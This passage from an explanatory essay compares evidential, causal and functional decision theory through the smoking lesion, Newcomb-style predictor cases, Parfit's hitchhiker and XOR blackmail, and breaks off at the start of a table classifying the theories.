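Eells also complained that the problem is contrived once spelled out, because the agent has to choose without knowing her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that it treats EDT even more unfairly than people suppose. They imagine an evidential agent living among other evidential agents. None of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion, and the probabilities that persuade her to refrain are false. For those probabilities to be true, she would have to live among people who follow some other theory, and not know this or her own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused", say they include it only for its historical importance, and recommend that philosophers abandon it.

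Functional and causal agents could both face the problem with accurate beliefs. Those with the lesion would smoke, those without it would refrain, and the correlation would be as strong as it is in the story. So the usual comparison is between agents who have true beliefs and an evidential agent who has false ones, which breaks Yudkowsky and Soares's own rule that agents have accurate beliefs in a fair problem.

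Others have reached the same view of the problem. *The Smoking Lesion Doesn't Really Distinguish EDT from CDT*, a forum post, withdraws its author's earlier use of the case as an example of EDT failing. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz objects that Yudkowsky and Soares fault EDT over medical cases of this kind, even though Arif Ahmed and Huw Price have argued convincingly that genuine ones would have to be highly unusual. They would be unusual because the agent must have a desire strong enough to act on but too faint to notice, as well as good statistics about people who decide as she does.

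The rarity of smoking lesion cases alone can't excuse EDT, because evidential theorists count Newcomb's problem against CDT even though nobody has encountered such a predictor. To defend EDT, they need the stronger claim that the smoking lesion problem is incoherent for an evidential agent.

### Robots that don't know what they want

In *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, Abram Demski tries to make the problem coherent. The agents are robots of two types, built in equal numbers. Smoke-lovers value smoking at 10, while the other robots value it at −1 because cigarettes cost money. Both types value being destroyed at −100. A hunter with a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and leaves the other robots alone.

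Each robot has one module that holds its beliefs and another that combines those beliefs with its utility function to evaluate acts. The first module has no access to the utility function and can't observe the second module. A robot therefore acts on its preferences without knowing what they are, and has no tickle to notice. Every robot also occasionally smokes by accident, so that neither act has probability zero.

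Suppose these robots follow EDT. If they smoked only by accident, smoking wouldn't be evidence of anything, and the smoke-lovers would start to smoke for pleasure. Yudkowsky and Soares's population in which nobody smokes is unstable for the same reason. If all the smoke-lovers smoked, smoking would be a nearly certain sign of destruction. Smoking would then be worth about −90 and refraining about 0, so they would stop. They settle at a rate in between, where smoking and refraining are worth the same.

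A commenter calculated that rate and found that, with equal numbers of each type, smoke-lovers smoke about one and a half times as often as they would by accident alone. If the accident rate is 1%, they smoke about 1.5% of the time. A robot that smokes then has a 60% chance of being a smoke-lover, compared with 50% for one that refrains. The extra ten points of risk lower expected utility by 10, which is what a smoke-lover gains from smoking.

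The evidential robots now have accurate beliefs and still seem to make a mistake. The hunter will destroy the smoke-lovers whether or not they smoke, so nearly all the evidential ones give up 10 for nothing by not smoking. Causal smoke-lovers smoke. Demski adds that choosing a policy before making any observations wouldn't help the evidential robots, because they make no observations in this problem and so would choose with the same information. The suggested diagnosis, which is related to the earlier theorem about screening off, is that when an agent can't condition on everything that feeds into her decision, CDT compensates by cutting the links that this knowledge would have screened off.

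Demski admits that the robots are badly designed, though people may be ignorant of their own values in a somewhat similar way. Demski leaves open whether the lesson is to adopt CDT or just to avoid this kind of ignorance.

### The same ignorance turned against CDT

Another commenter changed the payoffs so that the robots no longer mind being destroyed. Smoking still gives a smoke-lover 10, but it later causes an illness worth −100 unless the hunter destroys the robot first. Smoking is therefore worth 10 to a smoke-lover that the hunter destroys and −90 to one that survives, while refraining is worth 0. The other robots lose 100 by smoking whether or not the hunter comes, so they never smoke.

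An evidential smoke-lover reasons that only smoke-lovers choose to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly on the hunter's list, so smoking is worth about 10, and it smokes. A causal smoke-lover keeps the probability of being on the list at one half:

0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

It refrains, and so do all the other causal smoke-lovers, although every one of them is on the list and would have gained 10.

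The commenter traces both examples to the same flaw. A smoke-lover allows that it might belong to the other type but evaluates that possibility with a smoke-lover's utilities. The robots' ignorance of their own type produces an apparent counterexample to each theory, and it is hard to see why only the one against EDT should count.

A third commenter defended the causal answer with a story about a magic sword. A good person who takes the sword gains 10, while an evil person who takes it is tormented for life, a loss of 100. These payoffs match the robots', and people don't know whether they are good or evil. A good person who thinks that most people are evil would seem wise to leave the sword alone, and a causal agent takes it only if she is more than 90% sure that she is good. This is intuitively appealing, but she could work out that evil people never take the sword, because by their own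 utilities they can only lose, so the misfortune she fears never happens to anyone.

Demski looked for a rule that would handle both examples, and tried comparing each act with its alternative while holding fixed whatever choosing the act would reveal. In the original example, a robot that smokes is probably doomed, but it does 10 better than if it were equally doomed and refrained, so the rule gives the right answer. In the altered example, smoking again gains 10. But a robot that refrains has at most a 50% chance of being a smoke-lover, so smoking would be worth −40 or less to it, and refraining gains at least 40. The rule therefore gets this example wrong, and Demski conceded that it achieves less than it had seemed to.

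### What a functional robot would do

Yudkowsky and Soares's graph for the lesion fits these robots too, with one decision function for each type. A functional smoke-lover sets the output of the smoke-lovers' function. If it turns out to be the other type, a different function controls its act, and it doesn't smoke. Leaving accidents aside, the values for a smoke-lover under the three theories are:

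| Problem | Act | EDT | CDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demski's robots | Smoke | −50 | −40 | −45 |
| | Refrain | −50 | −50 | −50 |
| Altered payoffs | Smoke | 10 | −40 | 5 |
| | Refrain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only the functional smoke-lover firmly prefers to smoke in both problems. Its advantage is 5 in each, which is the probability of being a smoke-lover multiplied by 10, the value of smoking to a smoke-lover.

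This apparent success for FDT depends on how the robot picks out its decision function. The robot's beliefs don't include its type, yet it sets the output of the smoke-lovers' function and not the other one, so the choice of node supplies information that its beliefs lack. Suppose it instead thinks of "my decision function, whichever that is". This is similar in spirit to Schwarz's suggestion in *On Functional Decision Theory* that an agent suppose only that she is the kind of agent who makes a given choice. When the robot sets the output of "my decision function" to "smoke", it imagines smoking whichever type it is. It then calculates −40 for smoking in both problems, as a causal robot does, and refrains in the second. If it conditioned on the output of "my decision function" instead of setting it, it would treat smoking as evidence of its type, as an evidential robot does.

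In the smoking lesion problem, FDT and EDT give different advice only if the agent doesn't know her own desires, and even then we must first settle what counts as her decision function. If she can feel her cravings, both theories allow her to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares base their case against EDT on other correlations, some of which would mislead an agent who follows EDT even if she knew her desires perfectly.

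## Correlations that bypass the decision function

When choosing, an evidential agent considers every correlation between her act and the rest of the world, whereas a functional agent considers only those produced by the act itself or by the output of her decision function. The two theories therefore disagree about bypassing correlations, which neither the act nor the function's output produces.

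A correlation that bypasses the decision function can enter the graph in two places. In Newcomb's problem, conditioning on the agent's act, conditioning on the output F of her decision function, and setting F all gave the same value. Conditioning on the act can give a different value from conditioning on F when something besides F influences both the act and the payoff, because the act then carries information that F does not. Conditioning on F can give a different value from setting F when something upstream of F also affects the payoff by a route that doesn't go through F. The smoking lesion is an awkward example because, unlike other cases, it requires the agent to be ignorant of her own desires.

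### The cosmic ray problem

Yudkowsky and Soares consider a choice between $1 and $100. If an evidential agent is certain that she will take the $1, the evidential value of taking the $100 is undefined, and they conclude that she takes the $1. Schwarz objects in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this conclusion needs two assumptions: that an act with probability zero has no evidential value, and that any number beats an undefined one. Many writers, from Kolmogorov to Hájek, have rejected the first. Hájek treats conditional probability as basic instead of defining it as a ratio, so an agent can have a probability for what follows if she takes the $100 even though she is sure she won't. Schwarz sees no reason to accept the second. An undefined value leaves a gap in EDT, because the theory then recommends neither option.

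The usual defense of EDT is that the agent should never be completely certain, because a cosmic ray might strike her brain and make her take the other bill. Yudkowsky and Soares turn this defense into a new problem, in which a ray has a tiny chance of making the agent do the opposite of what she would otherwise have done. If she learns this has happened, she has to pay $1,000 for a hospital check-up.

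Suppose she is sure that her deliberation will end in a decision to take the $1. She would then take the $100 only if a ray hit her, so her evidential values are

Taking $100: $100 − $1,000 = −$900

Taking $1: $1

The evidential agent takes the $1, as she expected. Her belief about herself is true, and on the rare occasions when she takes the $100, a cosmic ray is responsible and she loses $900. The case is therefore fairer to EDT than the smoking lesion problem, where the evidential agent's beliefs are false.

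The opposite expectation would also confirm itself. If she were sure of deciding on the $100, taking the $1 would be a sign of a ray and would be worth −$999, so she would take the $100. A slight doubt is also enough to undo the expectation of taking the $1. If the chance of a ray is one in a million, taking the $100 looks better once she thinks there is about a ten-in-a-million chance that she will decide on it. Yudkowsky and Soares have shown that EDT can sustain a foolish expectation, but not that it would lead an undecided agent into one.

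Knowing her own desires doesn't help her, because her trouble comes from being so sure what she will decide. Jeffrey's ratification test doesn't help either, because both decisions pass it. Each looks best once she is sure she has made it.

A causal agent assigns the ray the same probability whichever bill she takes, so she prefers the $100 by $99. A functional agent chooses the output of her decision function. Her act nearly always matches that output, so she reaches almost the same figure. If someone told either agent that she takes the $100 only when a ray hits her, she would still take it, and the warning would be false. An evidential agent could do the same if she conditioned on her decision instead of her physical act, because deciding to take the $100 is not evidence of a ray. This requires that she give that decision a nonzero probability.

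### Predicting from nationality

A correlation can also arise from something upstream of the decision function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill imagines a predictor who has no model of anyone's reasoning and knows only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. A predictor might instead go by how people have acted before, or paint the transparent box in the agent's favorite color so that she will struggle to leave it behind. MacAskill thinks most ways of predicting a choice don't involve modeling the agent's reasoning. Predictions only slightly better than chance are enough to create a Newcomb problem.

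Suppose that half the participants are Scottish, that 80% of Scots one-box, and that 20% of the English do. The predictor fills the opaque box for Scots and leaves it empty for everyone else, so it is right 80% of the time. A participant knows this record but not which nation tends to one-box. If she considers herself typical of her own nation, her choice is evidence about its habits, and so about the box. Her evidential values are

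One-boxing: 0.8 × $1,000,000 = $800,000

Two-boxing: 0.2 × $1,001,000 + 0.8 × $1,000 = $201,000

An evidential agent one-boxes, but on the natural reading of FDT, a functional agent two-boxes. Her nation's habits influence both her reasoning and the forecast, but no arrow runs from her own output to the forecast. When she sets F, the probability of a full box does not change, so two-boxing gains her $1,000.

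The disagreement disappears if the participant knows both her nationality and the predictor's rule. As one commenter on MacAskill's essay noted, an English participant would then know her box was empty whatever she did, so an evidential agent would two-box too.

### Predictors that could exist

Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, describes how someone could build a statistical predictor with present-day methods. The predictor examines each participant, sorts her into a category and predicts her choice. She then goes to another room, where she can deliberate for as long as she likes. One category might contain people who were born in North America, have never taken a philosophy course, are shorter than 180 cm and have a brain volume above 1,300 cm³. Four such yes-or-no attributes give 16 categories. Height could help with prediction, for instance because it correlates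 with sex, even though it hardly causes anyone to one-box.

The predictor should not simply forecast whatever most people in a category do, because this would usually make it more accurate for two-boxers than for one-boxers, or the reverse. Neal evens out the accuracy by having the predictor randomize. In a simple example, there are two categories:

| Category | Share of participants | Share who one-box | Chance that the predictor forecasts one-boxing |
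|---|---|---|---|
| First | 80% | 5% | 13.9% |
| Second | 20% | 55% | 100% |

If the predictor forecast the majority choice, it would be right for 73% of one-boxers and 89% of two-boxers. With the probabilities in the table, it is right for 77% of each, so one-boxing has an evidential value of $770,000 and two-boxing $231,000.

To learn how often each category one-boxes, the predictor has to convince a first group of people that it has a certain accuracy, then watch what they choose. Asking them what they would do is unreliable, since they might act differently with real money at stake. If their choices don't support the claimed accuracy, the predictor tries a lower figure on a new group, and repeats this until the claimed accuracy matches the real one. Neal admits that this would take ample funds and "flexible ethical principles".

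Neal describes an experiment by Shafir and Tversky (1992) that is close to the first stage. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. There was no such program, but 65% of them took one box. Afterwards, Shafir and Tversky found a simple rule that would have correctly predicted the choices of about 70% of each group. That figure is probably too high, because they chose the rule using the same 40 people.

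The participant's knowledge matters as much as the predictor's accuracy. If she knows that she is in the first category and that the predictor forecasts one-boxing for 13.9% of its members, her box has a 13.9% chance of being full whichever act she chooses, so EDT recommends two-boxing. EDT can recommend one-boxing only if she lacks some information, such as how people in her category usually choose. Neal gives the example of a new philosophy graduate student who hasn't heard what her fellow students think of the problem. If she considers herself typical, she can treat her choice as evidence of theirs, and therefore of the forecast. But if she came to philosophy from military intelligence, she might reasonably doubt that the predictor's record applies to her.

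The student's ignorance is much more ordinary than that of Demski's robots, which don't know what they want. She may know all her desires and still not know what philosophy students do.

Neal thinks two-boxing is plainly rational in these cases and counts them in favor of CDT. (Neal separately considers a predictor that simulates people's thoughts.) An evidential theorist can answer that one-boxers leave with far more money on average. But FDT, on its natural reading, also recommends two-boxing here, so these cases don't favor CDT over FDT.

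### Accepting two-boxing

A functional theorist can accept that she should two-box against a predictor who bases the prediction on nationality. In a comment on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, Demski suggests separating evidential Newcomb problems from functional ones. Functional theorists already one-box in the transparent version, where evidential theorists do not, so cases where only evidential theorists one-box should not be surprising. Another commenter says the agent should one-box if the predictor uses features that depend on her decision, and two-box if it uses features that don't.

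The precommitment test from the smoking lesion problem makes the same distinction. A causal agent would pay to bind herself to one-boxing before a predictor studied her reasoning, but not before a predictor looked at her passport, because binding herself would not change that forecast.

MacAskill replies that this gives up much of the original motivation for FDT, because the intuition in favor of one-boxing didn't seem to depend on whether the predictor ran a simulation or forecast the choice some other way.

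The example with Scots and the English also weakens the argument from earnings. One-boxers average $800,000 and two-boxers $201,000, but a functional theorist who two-boxes has to say that these averages are misleading, since two-boxers do $1,000 better than one-boxers within each nationality. Causal theorists say the same about the original problem, where two-boxers do $1,000 better among people facing full boxes and among people facing empty ones. To keep the argument from earnings, a functional theorist must compare what an agent would earn if her decision function had different outputs, not just what one-boxers and two-boxers take home. That standard is coherent, but it assumes the kind of dependence that causal theorists reject.

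### Letting dependence come in degrees

Demski also suggests that the forecast may depend on the agent's output, but only weakly. Suppose she is Scottish, and 10% of Scots grew up with a fairy tale that helped lead her to two-box. If her reasoning had led her to one-box, the reasoning of that 10% might have too, and the statistics about Scots would have been slightly different.

Whether this is enough to change her choice depends on how the predictor uses the statistics. If it fills the box for every Scot because most Scots (80%) one-box, a shift of 10 percentage points doesn't change what the majority does, and she should two-box. If it instead fills each Scot's box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, the same shift is worth an expected $100,000 to her, and she should one-box. In that case, one-boxing and two-boxing would be equally good for her if only one Scot in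 a thousand reasoned as she does.

Graded dependence therefore recovers some of the one-boxing that MacAskill thinks FDT should recommend, but it makes the advice very sensitive to how many other people's choices would change with the agent's, and how far. Nobody knows how to measure this. MacAskill says that without a theory of the relevant counterfactuals, FDT is "not a new decision theory so much as a promissory note". Demski replies that causal theorists also take their graphs as given, though they at least have Pearl's methods for learning them.

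### From a lesion to a predictor

MacAskill also argues that FDT draws a sharp line between statistical regularities and predictions when no such line exists. Suppose that a physical condition S, similar to the lesion, makes people tend to one-box and also causes money to appear in their boxes. FDT treats the link as a mere statistical regularity and recommends two-boxing. Now suppose instead that someone examines each participant for S and fills the boxes of those who have it. Because an agent is now making predictions, MacAskill expects a functional theorist to switch to one-boxing, and asks why passing the influence through another agent should matter so much. There are also many cases in between, such as one where the examiner barely understands what she is doing.

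This first version of the argument wrongly treats a forecast based on S as if it depended on the agent's decision. A commenter who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute pointed out that S is still upstream of the decision. An examiner who looks for S is therefore like one who checks passports, and an agent following functional decision theory should two-box against both. The forecast depends on her output only if the examiner works out what she will conclude, as someone might do with a detailed enough scan of her brain.

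In MacAskill's second version, which is harder to answer, S itself gradually becomes more complicated until it amounts to a predictor that models the agent's reasoning. At some point, a tiny physical change would switch FDT's recommendation from two-boxing to one-boxing.

Demski and others reply that every theory has such switches. Someone choosing between two hotels will change her mind at some exact price, and a small change in the odds can make insurance worth buying. When an agent is unsure of the causal structure, a slight shift in her probabilities can also change what CDT recommends.

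The reply works if dependence comes in degrees. If *m* is the probability that the process follows the agent's output instead of varying independently of it, her choice switches from two-boxing to one-boxing at *m* = 0.1%, the same break-even point as for a predictor that sometimes tosses a coin. The two acts are equally good there, so choosing the wrong one near that point loses her little. But if dependence is all or nothing, *m* jumps from 0 to 1. Just before the change, two-boxing is better by $1,000, and just after it, one-boxing is better by $999,000. The value of the hotel guest's options doesn't jump like this. So a functional theorist who accepts two-boxing against predictors that use nationality still needs degrees of dependence for the cases in between, and doesn't know how to measure them.

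### Which algorithm is running?

A deeper worry is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. MacAskill compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one doesn't. If the sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer. If the convention there is reversed, it runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. MacAskill thinks the physical facts don't settle which description is right. Similarly, the predictor's simulation would be an instance of the agent's decision function under one interpretation of the predictor's symbols but not under another. FDT would therefore recommend one-boxing under the first interpretation and two-boxing under the second.

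A commenter replied that the two calculators are isomorphic, meaning that their states correspond one to one, and that this is all FDT needs. An agent who outputs "one-box" can match her output with a French simulation's "une boîte", because that correspondence is what matters for the money. This reply can be extended, because even if the foreign calculator computes the negative of each sum, its display still depends on the sum. If 6288 + 1048 had a different answer, both displays would change. An FDT agent needs the forecast to depend on her function's output, which doesn't require the predictor to run an identical algorithm.

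This generosity makes MacAskill's other point more pressing. On most accounts, a process runs an algorithm if some mapping connects its physical states with the algorithm's steps, and very many mappings exist. Part of the US economy might happen to match the agent's decision function. To imagine a different output, she would then have to imagine a different economy too, although the economy is clearly irrelevant to her choice of boxes. Demski agrees that a satisfactory account must avoid this result, and calls the problem one of the main obstacles to finding one. He suggests that these counterfactuals might be subjective, as probabilities are for a Bayesian, but concedes that less indeterminacy would still be better. Causal and evidential agents can choose between one box and two without determining which processes run their decision functions.

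### Paying for better news

Some recent cases meant to challenge EDT don't involve a predictor. *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich* (Isaacs and Levinstein 2024) describes a prisoner, John, whose captors have secretly tossed a fair coin. They will free him if it landed heads and torture him if it landed tails. Before either happens, he goes through two rounds in a cell with a light. If the coin landed tails, the light flashes red with 90% probability and green with 10%. If it landed heads, these probabilities are reversed. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the device so that it shows red in any later round. After each round, his captors erase his memory of it. He is certain that he makes the same choice every time he sees red. He now sees a red light and must decide whether to pay.

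Paying can't change how the coin landed, but it does change what a red light indicates. To avoid a dispute about how to reason when two experiences are exactly alike, Isaacs and Levinstein also give a version in which one of the two lights is bright and the other dim, in random order. Suppose John sees a dim red light. If he never pays, this light had a 90% chance of being red after tails and a 10% chance after heads, so his probability of torture is 90%. If he always pays, a red light in the first round guarantees another in the second. The dim light then had a 94.5% chance of being red after tails and a 14.5% chance after heads, and his probability of torture is

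0.945 / (0.945 + 0.145) ≈ 86.7%.

Paying therefore lowers his probability of torture by 3.3 percentage points. If avoiding torture is worth $1,000,000 to him, the evidential value of paying is about $33,000 higher than that of not paying, minus a dollar or two. EDT therefore recommends paying, even though the payment only produces extra red lights, which make each one weaker evidence of torture.

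The argument from earnings doesn't help evidential theorists here, because payers suffer torture exactly as often as people who refuse, and they lose money too. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, the tickle defense doesn't help either, because John's actual choice matters, not a desire he might notice beforehand. They allow that requiring his choice to be ratifiable would probably change the verdict, but they distrust this requirement because it sometimes rules out every available act.

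A functional agent in John's place refuses to pay. The output of his decision function determines what he does in both rounds, so he counts both possible payments and the extra red light, but it doesn't determine how the coin lands. He therefore assigns tails the same probability whether he pays or refuses, be it 50% or 90%, and paying only costs him money. Like an evidential agent, he takes into account the correlation between his choices in the two rounds, but he ignores the correlation between his choice and the coin. According to Isaacs and Levinstein, this is why FDT can recommend one-boxing without "managing the news", which was Lewis's objection to EDT.

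### Leaving a computer alone

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, looks for a difference between EDT and CDT in everyday life. In the example, someone has a computer that usually works but sometimes freezes. She knows nothing about repairs, and there is no shop nearby. She reasons that leaving the computer alone won't affect how well it works and that anything she tries will probably make it worse, so she concludes that she should leave it alone.

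According to Vassend, EDT can't accommodate both premises. An evidential theorist would naturally take the first to mean that the computer is as likely to work given that she leaves it alone as it is overall, and the second to mean that it is less likely to work given that she tampers with it. But the overall probability is an average across everything she might do. If the computer is less likely than average to work given that she tampers with it, it must be more likely than average to work given that she leaves it alone. So on EDT, an act she believes makes no difference can never be uniquely best.

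Suppose that the computer works when two of its parts are in the same state, and that one part follows the other 95% of the time. If she forces that part into a fixed state, it stops following, and the two match only half the time. If there is a 10% chance that she will tamper, the overall probability that the computer works is

0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50% = 90.5%.

Leaving it alone therefore raises the probability from 90.5% to 95%.

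An evidential agent still leaves the computer alone, because 95% is better than 50%. Vassend accepts that EDT can give the right verdict, but objects that it can't reproduce the reasoning, which people often rely on when they have no precise probabilities. An evidential theorist can reply that "won't affect how well it works" compares leaving the computer alone with how it runs undisturbed, not with an average that includes her own tampering. Vassend answers that she would then need two sets of probabilities, one for the undisturbed system and one for the system that includes her, and that only causal ideas explain the difference.

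The proof also has a gap, because it requires some chance that she will tamper, which Vassend's stated assumptions don't guarantee. If she is certain to leave the computer alone, the average is 95%, and both premises can be true. She can still have a probability for what would follow from tampering if, as Vassend allows, conditional probabilities are basic rather than defined as ratios of unconditional probabilities.

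Vassend doesn't discuss FDT, but a functional agent would also leave the computer alone. The functional agent's graph contains a node for her own output, so she faces the same puzzle as the evidential agent. If she gives both outputs some probability, the overall chance that the computer works is again an average across them, and setting the output to "leave it alone" raises that chance. Vassend's causal agent avoids the puzzle only because her acts are operations on the graph, not nodes in it. The result in this example therefore depends on whether an agent includes her own choice in her model of the system, not on which correlations she keeps.

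## Updating on observations as a separate disagreement

Evidential, causal and functional theorists disagree about how an agent should use her observations, as well as about which correlations she should consider. Standard EDT and CDT are updateful, which means that an agent first updates her probabilities on everything she has seen and then uses them to value her acts. FDT is updateless, which means that an agent judges her response to an observation by the probabilities she held before the observation.

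This second disagreement has no effect in Newcomb's problem, because the agent sees nothing informative before she chooses. It matters when her observation depends on a prediction of how she will respond to it.

### Two full boxes

Yudkowsky and Soares take the transparent Newcomb problem from Gary Drescher (2006), in which the agent can see into both boxes before choosing. The predictor, which is right 99% of the time, put $1,000,000 in the second box if it expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Otherwise it left the second box empty. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

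An evidential agent one-boxes in the original problem because her act is evidence about the contents of the opaque box. Here she can see the contents, so her act gives her no further evidence. One-boxing is worth $1,000,000 to her and two-boxing is worth $1,001,000. A causal agent calculates the same values, so both agents two-box.

A functional agent's graph has two nodes for her decision function: F(full), its output when she sees a full box, and F(empty), its output when she sees an empty one. The prediction depends on F(full). The prediction also determines what she sees, and therefore which of the two outputs controls her act. Since she has seen a full box, she sets F(full). Let *q* be her probability of two-boxing when the box is empty. The two values are

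F(full) outputs "one-box": 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × *q* × $1,000 = $990,000 + $10*q*

F(full) outputs "two-box": 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × *q* × $1,000 = $10,010 + $990*q*

One-boxing is better whatever *q* is. *q* should be 1, because taking only an empty box pays nothing, and one-boxing is then worth $990,010 and two-boxing $11,000. So the functional agent leaves the $1,000 behind. When she considers two-boxing, she imagines that the second box is probably empty, even though she can see a million dollars in it.

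She does use her observation, since she would have set F(empty) and taken both boxes if the second box had been empty. But she uses it only to choose which node to set, and does not then condition on it. Yudkowsky and Soares write "OBS = full" as a condition in one line, but neither their arithmetic nor their general formula includes it. If she set F(full) and then conditioned on the full box, she would value one-boxing at $1,000,000 and two-boxing at $1,001,000, so she would two-box like the other agents.

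Schwarz says in *On Functional Decision Theory* that two-boxing is the rational choice here, though he grants that almost all one-boxers get a million dollars and most two-boxers get $1,000.

Yudkowsky and Soares answer partly with an argument about information. Suppose an evidential agent could wear a blindfold, and the predictor forecast what she would do with it on. She would then face the original Newcomb problem and expect $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so she should be willing to pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing the boxes. A functional agent expects $990,000 with the blindfold and $990,010 without it. Looking is worth $10 to her because she can take the $1,000 in the rare cases when the predictor has wrongly left the other box empty.

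### Parfit's hitchhiker

A problem from Derek Parfit has the same structure in a more familiar setting. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take her to the city if she will withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can tell with 99% accuracy whether the agent will keep it. Being left in the desert would cost the agent the equivalent of $1,000,000. She arrives safely in the city and must decide whether to pay.

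Evidential and causal agents both refuse, because they are already in the city and paying only loses them $1,000. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't sincerely promise to pay, and the driver almost always leaves them there. A functional agent considers how her output for "I am in the city" affects the driver's judgment:

Paying: 0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

Refusing: 0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

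Paying is better by $979,010, which is also the advantage of one-boxing in the transparent Newcomb problem when *q* is 1. The advantages are equal because subtracting $1,001,000 from every payoff in that problem gives the payoffs in this one, with rescue in place of the full box.

Many people still feel that the hitchhiker should pay and that the agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is due to the framing. One story emphasizes death in the desert and the other emphasizes money left on a table, and refusing to pay the driver also means betraying someone who saved your life. This explanation weakens the intuition for paying as much as the intuition for two-boxing, since people may favor paying out of gratitude or because they value keeping a promise.

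A functional agent's reason for paying also depends on how the driver predicts her choice. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, an online defense of FDT, objects that a human driver relies on cues like facial expressions and does not run the hitchhiker's algorithm. If the hitchhiker's expression merely correlates with her later choice, the correlation does not depend on her decision function, and a functional agent should refuse to pay. The objection is weaker if the driver is detecting an intention to pay, because the hitchhiker can form that intention by working out what she will do in the city.

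### When it matters whether an agent updates

A policy specifies a response to every possible observation. Its ex ante expected utility is its expected utility under the probabilities the agent held before she observed anything:

Σ P(*x*, given the policy) · E[V, given *x* and the policy],

where *x* runs over the possible observations. Suppose that her response to one observation affects neither the probability of any observation nor the payoffs that follow the others. Each response then appears in only one term of the sum, multiplied by a fixed probability. To maximize the whole sum, she can maximize each term separately, which means choosing the act that is best given what she has seen. In such problems updateful and updateless agents choose alike.

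William MacAskill overlooks this when he objects to the ex ante standard in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. He imagines choosing between an avocado sandwich and a hummus sandwich. He used to think he preferred avocado, but he has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He says that an agent who maximized expected utility by her earlier probabilities would wrongly choose avocado. Abram Demski replies in the comments that those probabilities favor the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turns out to prefer. If she had been 70% sure that she preferred avocado, for instance, always choosing avocado would have given her a 70% chance of getting the better sandwich, while Demski's policy would have guaranteed it.

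In the transparent Newcomb problem, switching from one-boxing to two-boxing when the box is full raises the payoff in that case by $1,000, but it also lowers the probability of seeing a full box from 99% to 1%. An agent that updates on seeing the full box considers only the first effect.

### XOR blackmail

Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their case against EDT on XOR blackmail, which Soares and Fallenstein devised. An agent hears a rumor that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest predictor, assumed infallible for simplicity, finds out whether the rumor is true and foresees how she would respond to a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends the letter only if exactly one of these is true (hence "XOR", or "exclusive or"): she has no termites and will pay, or she has termites and will not pay. She receives the letter, which explains all this.

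An evidential agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, whereas if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays, although paying doesn't affect whether she has termites. A causal agent assigns the same probability to having termites whether she pays or refuses, so she refuses and saves the $1,000.

A functional agent also refuses, but for a different reason. Her output for "I have received the letter" affects whether the letter arrives, and does not affect whether there are termites. If *t* is the probability of termites before any letter comes, her values are

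Paying: −$1,000,000*t* − $1,000(1 − *t*)

Refusing: −$1,000,000*t*

An agent disposed to pay gets the letter only when she has no termites, so she loses an extra $1,000 with probability 1 − *t*. An agent disposed to refuse gets it only when she does have termites, and loses nothing extra. Refusing is therefore better by $1,000(1 − *t*), or $990 if the chance of termites is 1%.

The causal and functional agents would also disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal agent thinks she would still have received the letter and any infestation would still have been there, which would make the infallible predictor wrong. The functional agent thinks that if she had paid and the house had termites, no letter would have come.

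Yudkowsky and Soares present the case as a failure of conditioning, in which EDT keeps a correlation it should have broken. But the evidential agent goes wrong only because she conditions on the letter first. Before it arrives, her disposition to pay tells her nothing about termites. If she compares the two policies by her earlier probabilities, she gets exactly the functional values, and refuses. An updateless evidential agent therefore avoids the trap without any intervention:

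| | Updates on the letter | Does not update on the letter |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on her response | Pays | Refuses |
| Intervenes on her response | Refuses | Refuses |

Either change to standard EDT is enough to prevent the payment. XOR blackmail therefore tests both whether an agent should update and which kind of dependence she should use, so it can't show by itself that she should intervene.

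Yudkowsky and Soares add that neither self-knowledge nor ratification would stop an evidential agent who updates on her observations from paying. They are right if the predictor foresees the act itself, because an accidental refusal would then prove that she has termites, even when she knows she has decided to pay. If the predictor foresaw only her decision, an accidental refusal would be no evidence of termites, and Jeffrey's ratification test would rule out paying.

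### A threat that depends on a prediction

In another of Yudkowsky and Soares's cases, a blackmailer has written a program that will publish information damaging to both the blackmailer and the agent, costing each of them $1,000,000. Once the program is running, the agent can stop it only by sending $1,000. The blackmailer runs it only after predicting that she will pay. If she finds the program running and follows either evidential or causal decision theory, she compares losing $1,000 with losing $1,000,000 and pays.

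A functional agent refuses if the predictor is good enough. Suppose that the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay and mistakenly threatens a fraction *e* of those who would not. The ex ante cost of paying is $1,000, and the ex ante cost of refusing is $1,000,000*e*, so she refuses when *e* is below 0.1%. At 0.09%, she refuses even while holding a threat that she knows the blackmailer made by mistake. (Yudkowsky and Soares say that she pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but this must be a slip, because refusing would then cost only $110 on average.)

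She refuses because she weighs the rare large loss against the frequent small one, using probabilities from before the threat, and not because she follows a general rule against giving in.

### Three separate choices

The researcher Scott Garrabrant has suggested classifying decision theories by three independent choices, as *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners’ Dilemma* reports. A theory can use conditional probabilities or counterfactuals. It can be updateful or updateless. And it can treat an agent as a particular physical thing or as an algorithm, which might run in several places. This gives a grid of eight possible theories, four of which matter here:

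| Theory | How the agent supposes an act | Observations | What the agent is |
|---|---|---|---|
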